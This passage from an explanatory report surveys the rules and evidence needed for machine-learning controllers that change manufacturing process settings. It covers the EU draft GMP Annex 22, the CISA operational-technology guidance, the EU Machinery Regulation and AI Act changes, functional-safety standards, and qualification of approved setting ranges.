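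A tested model may behave differently after a change to the software or sensors it works with. During the trials that Luo and colleagues describe, engineers made several changes to the software that turned the controller's decisions into machine commands, and a recalibration made some temperature readings jump. The release record should therefore include the versions of the model, its thresholds and the command software, along with the sensors' calibration dates. A change to any of these should lead to at least a short return to shadow mode and approved corrections.

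## What regulators and standards require

A factory with good evidence that its controller works may still not be free to use it, because a law, an inspector or a customer may require a kind of evidence the factory doesn't have. No single set of rules covers models that change process settings. The rules that apply depend mainly on what the factory makes and whether a wrong correction could hurt someone.

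### Medicines: the draft Annex 22

The most detailed proposal concerns medicines. In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on a new annex to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, which inspectors use to judge drug factories. The proposed *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Changing the settings of a drug-making process will usually be a critical application.

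The annex is not in force. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the annex drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft on 4 November 2026, and that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final document by the end of the year. Drapeau's *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) reports that the inspectors planned to send the Commission a final text in the fourth quarter, so publication could come later.

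Under the draft, a model in a critical application should be static, meaning it does not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could qualify if engineers froze it before release and it always chose the same setting for the same readings. A controller that keeps learning from each batch could not qualify, nor could a language-model agent like the GPT-4o agent that ran a plastic printer. The draft allows generative AI to do non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for its output.

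The factory may replace one static model with another, but it has to document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest. At the Liveline system's rate of about ten new models per product a year, the factory would have to decide whether to retest about ten times a year for each product. A run-to-run controller updates its estimate after every measurement, but engineers program its formula instead of training it, so the annex does not cover the formula. The draft does not explain how to treat a static model that works inside such a loop, although this design is common.

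The testing rules require an expert in the process to approve the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they want to automate, so many would have to measure it first.

The test data have to include rare conditions and enough cases for each subgroup. A factory that makes four products on three machines and wants to show an error rate below 1% for every combination needs about 300 error-free cases in each of the 12 subgroups, or about 3,600 in all.

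The people who develop the model must never have had access to the test data, and the factory has to record how many times it has used those data. Choosing among models by their scores on the same test data can inflate the reported accuracy. For example, if a team tests 20 models on the same 200 parts, each model has a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 94% by luck alone. If the team releases that model and reports its score, it overstates the model's accuracy by about four points.

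During testing, the system should log the model's confidence in each answer and the features that led to it. The draft also calls for a suitable confidence threshold and suggests letting the model mark very uncertain cases as "undecided". After release, the factory has to monitor the model's performance and check that its inputs still resemble those it was tested on.

If a person makes the final decision, the factory may test the model less, but it has to monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task, and may have to review every output. Ung's experiment, in which most students followed a wrong diagnosis, suggests that replacing some testing with human review is risky. In a real case described by Pharmaceutical Online, a drug company used an AI tool to rate how serious its production deviations were, and its quality team approved each rating. Only a later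 review of several months of ratings revealed that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging.

The draft's example metrics, such as sensitivity and specificity, leave a gap for automatic correction because they measure whether single answers are right. A controller can overcorrect even when each of its answers is sensible, as the shadow-mode example showed, so a factory would also need to test the whole control loop.

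### The dispute over adaptive and generative models

EMA is reconsidering the exclusion. Its *Good manufacturing practice* reports that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, and announces a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about possible safeguards. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA asked the experts how to validate adaptive models, how safeguards could stay effective when the model changes, and whether no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough for some critical decisions.

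Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that EFPIA, the European federation of drug makers, has called for risk-based guidance on AI. The law firm's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) argues that current US and EU rules can accommodate AI, provided that a factory justifies and governs it like any other control.

Drapeau adds that GMP has never required identical results every time. Potency tests on living cells vary, and so does people's work, which factories manage through training, procedures and monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken a more flexible approach than the European draft. Its draft guidance of January 2025 proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use. In January 2026, EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles that include a risk-based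 approach and cover production, but Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* notes that they are not legally binding.

The case for excluding language models is that a manufacturer often cannot obtain the evidence the draft asks for. As Drapeau explains, a company that rents a language model cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data. The model's explanation of a decision is also generated text, and may not describe how the model reached that decision. The probability it assigns to the next word does not measure how likely the statement is to be true. The supplier may also change the model without the factory noticing, and the old test results would then be for a different system.

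Drapeau proposes qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and leaving the final decision with that person. This may work for documents, but it does not help with an agent that changes settings by itself, because no person makes the final decision. The exclusion is therefore easier to defend for autonomous correction than for most other uses of generative AI.

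The draft excludes both simple adaptive controllers and language models, but the exclusion is harder to defend for the controllers. If a controller can update only one offset between fixed limits, engineers can test the process at both ends of the range, whereas they cannot test everything a language model might propose. A risk-based rule could treat the two differently.

Regulators can use existing rules to act against manufacturers that misuse AI. In April 2026, according to Drapeau, the FDA relied on an existing regulation when it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

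### Industrial control: voluntary guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary and meant for operators of critical infrastructure, but many factories use the same kinds of controllers.

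The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices, but they do not forbid autonomous control. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds or alternative sensors that bring in a person at defined points. For a process as fast as the small 3D print in the earlier time budget, a threshold that pauses the machine is more useful than having a person approve each change.

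They are firmer on safety, advising that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also say that people remain responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly.

Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance what level of performance triggers the return, and update their existing safety procedures to cover how an AI system can fail and how to bypass it. The guidance treats drift as a fault in the model as well as the process, since a change in production can make a model less accurate. It recommends setting safe operating bounds to detect this, validating models regularly, and comparing the number of false alarms with that of real faults.

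To keep attackers out, the agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to it. This fits advisory systems better than correcting ones, because a correcting model has to send commands back in. A factory can reduce the conflict by running the model inside the control network, or by accepting only a few numbers from outside and having local software check them against fixed limits. The agencies also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, which lets investigators tell its changes from an operator's.

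### Machinery law and the EU AI Act

Machinery law is binding, but it protects people more than products. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets health and safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU, including machines that a company builds for its own use. It will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) notes that there is no transition period.

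The strictest rules apply to machine learning that performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that need assessment by an independent body. Two cover safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define that phrase, and Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that it could mean only models that keep learning after release, or also the far more common models that stop learning after training. Gowling WLG reads it broadly and expects any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function to need certification.

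Annex III of the regulation sets the technical requirements. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. It must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. People must be able to correct the machine's behaviour at all times to keep it safe.

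A factory that adds a learned controller to a machine it already owns can take on the duties of a manufacturer if the change is a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk, which must in turn require either new guards that involve changing the safety controls or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Letting a model choose among temperatures that the manufacturer already permits would not normally count, but letting it run a press faster might. If the press now takes 0.3 seconds to stop instead of 0.2, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 48 centimetres in that time instead of 32, and the existing light barrier may be too close.

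The EU AI Act could have added a second set of requirements for the same machines. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment for a machine and its AI.

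The amendment also clarifies when an AI system counts as a safety component. Its introduction excludes systems from "safety function" if they are meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety. Most defect-correcting models have such a purpose. But the legal definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A model that sets a furnace temperature to improve surface finish could therefore count as a safety component if a wrong setting might start a fire. An independent shutdown that prevents the fire whatever the model does would strengthen the argument that the model is not a safety component.

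Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machines will lack AI-specific duties on matters such as data governance until the Commission acts. This is true, but the move is not the only cause. The same amendment delayed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for AI in products until 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait for these duties even without the move. The move makes the outcome less certain because the new requirements are still to be written, and EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on their exact content.

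### Functional-safety standards

Engineers usually show that a safety system is reliable enough by following standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general. These standards assume that someone can specify what the software should do and check that it does it, which is difficult for a neural network. The joint guidance warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

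ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers guidance on this problem but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology by how far existing safety standards can be applied to it, and AI uses by how directly they affect a safety function. A model that makes decisions within the safety system needs the most evidence. A model at usage level C is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, while one at level D is separated well enough to have no effect on it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, to turn this guidance into requirements.

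A model that changes process settings will often belong in level C, because it can change how often the shutdown has to act. In the earlier example with an independent shutdown, overheating once a year led to an accident about once in 100 years. If a learned controller overheats the machine once a month, an accident happens about once in eight years, even with the same shutdown. Engineers therefore need to count every time the shutdown acts during the trial, even when it works correctly.

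### Parts approved for a fixed recipe

An improvement can make a part unsaleable even where no safety rule applies. In process qualification, a manufacturer makes parts with fixed settings, tests them and obtains approval only for later parts made the same way. This is common for products that must be destroyed to check their strength or purity.

Suppose a customer has approved a printed steel bracket made at 300 watts and 600 millimetres per second. As the bracket warms up, the controller lowers the power to 270 watts. This bracket may be better than one printed at a constant 300 watts, but nobody has tested the strength of brackets made this way. The approval doesn't cover it, so the factory may have to scrap a good part or ask for special permission.

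The solution is to qualify a range of settings instead of a single recipe. In medicines, the international guideline ICH Q8 calls such a range a design space, and moving within an approved design space does not count as a change to the process.

Qualifying a range for a setting takes more test parts than qualifying a single value. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of parts meet the specification, a factory needs to test 29 parts with no failures. If it tests two settings at every combination of their extremes and once in the middle, it needs 5 groups of 29, or 145 parts. With five settings it needs 33 groups, or 957 parts. Planned experiments that skip some combinations can reduce these numbers, but the amount of testing is still a good reason to let the model change only a few settings.

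Like the limits in the control software, the approved range has to cover combinations of settings. The model's limits should be narrower than the approved range. If the approval covers 240 to 340 watts at a given speed and the actual power can differ from the command by up to 2%, the model should choose only powers from 245 to 333 watts.

A controller that varies the power between 245 and 333 watts within one part may produce metal unlike that of any test part made at constant settings, even if it never leaves the approved range. Some qualification parts should therefore be made with the controller running, and the approval should limit how quickly a setting may change. The factory also needs to record the actual settings for each part and hold any part made outside the range for review.

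Approval of the range does not cover the model that selects values within it. If the factory retrains the model and keeps the same limits, the tests on the parts remain valid, but the factory still has to decide whether to retest the model.

### Evidence by sector

| Area | Force and date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines in the EU | Draft of July 2025, not final on 4 November 2026 | Performance of the old process, independent tests for each subgroup, change records |
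| Industrial control | Voluntary guidance of 3 December 2025 | Tests away from the live plant, a working return to non-AI control, logs of AI decisions |
| Machinery in the EU | Binding from 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Risk assessment, safety records, independent assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| Functional safety | ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), guidance only | Separation from the safety system, or a count of how often the model makes it act |
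| Parts with an approved recipe | Contract or product approval | Tests across the approved range with the controller running, settings recorded for each part |
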